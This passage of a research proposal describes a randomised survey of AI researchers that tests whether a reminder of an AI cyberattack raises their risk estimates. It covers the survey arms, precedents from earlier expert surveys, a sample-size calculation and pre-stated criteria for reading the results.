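1. The organisers invite researchers in daily batches, in random order, over eight weeks. Respondents first list every AI risk they can think of. They then give a probability and a severity for an AI cyberattack costing at least $100 billion by 2035 and for two control risks, a large AI-driven rise in inequality and a major earthquake. They finish with a short quiz on the Hugging Face attack.
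2. Those who passed the quiz read either a reminder of the attack or a neutral text of the same length. A random half of each group name their top three concerns from a list of 12 risks before giving probabilities, and the rest do so afterwards. Everyone ends with nine best-worst sets, by expected harm for half of the respondents and by worry for the others.
3. Everyone answers the main questions again, with no text to read.

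If a real incident happens during the eight weeks of invitations, the random batches also allow a before-and-after comparison. Most of the parts have a precedent, though often not with AI experts:

| Part | Tried on AI experts | Tried in other fields |
|---|---|---|
| Open question before any list | Yes, but about the greatest worry | Yes |
| Random wording or order | Yes, in ESPAI | Yes |
| Same questions to one panel | Yes, in LEAP, but not timed around an incident | Yes |
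| Dividing 100% among scenarios | Yes, in the 2021 survey | Yes |
| Timed answers | Apparently not | Yes, in telephone surveys |
| Reminder without new facts | Apparently not | Similar priming experiments |
| Before and after an unexpected event | Apparently not | Yes, mostly on political opinion |
| Best-worst scaling | Apparently not | Yes, including with food safety experts |

Suppose that 30% of the neutral group name cyberattacks among their top three concerns. The organisers need about 550 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 38% in the reminder group. If 80% of the original respondents pass the quiz and 70% of those return for the second questionnaire, the organisers must start with about 2,000 respondents. At a response rate of 10%, they must send 20,000 invitations, almost exactly as many as in ESPAI's 2024 wave.

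The organisers should publish in advance which results they would count for and against a salience effect:

- **For an effect on concerns only:** the reminder group names cyberattacks more often, but its probabilities and severities match the neutral group's.
- **For an effect on probabilities too:** the reminder group also gives cyberattacks a higher probability, and the gap closes by the third questionnaire. If the gap remains, the reminder probably made people think the matter through.
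- **For general alarm:** the reminder group's estimates for inequality and earthquakes rise as well.
- **Against:** the two groups give nearly the same answers. With 550 people in each, the margin of error for the share naming cyberattacks is between five and six points, so a difference near zero would rule out an effect of eight.

The third questionnaire is the weakest part, because some people will have dropped out by then and the sample is too small to detect the gap closing unless it closes almost completely. A result against salience would also apply only to reminders of this strength. Reading 100 words about an attack from months ago is much milder than hearing colleagues talk about one constantly for a week. Only a survey already running when the next incident happens could measure the effect of that stronger exposure.
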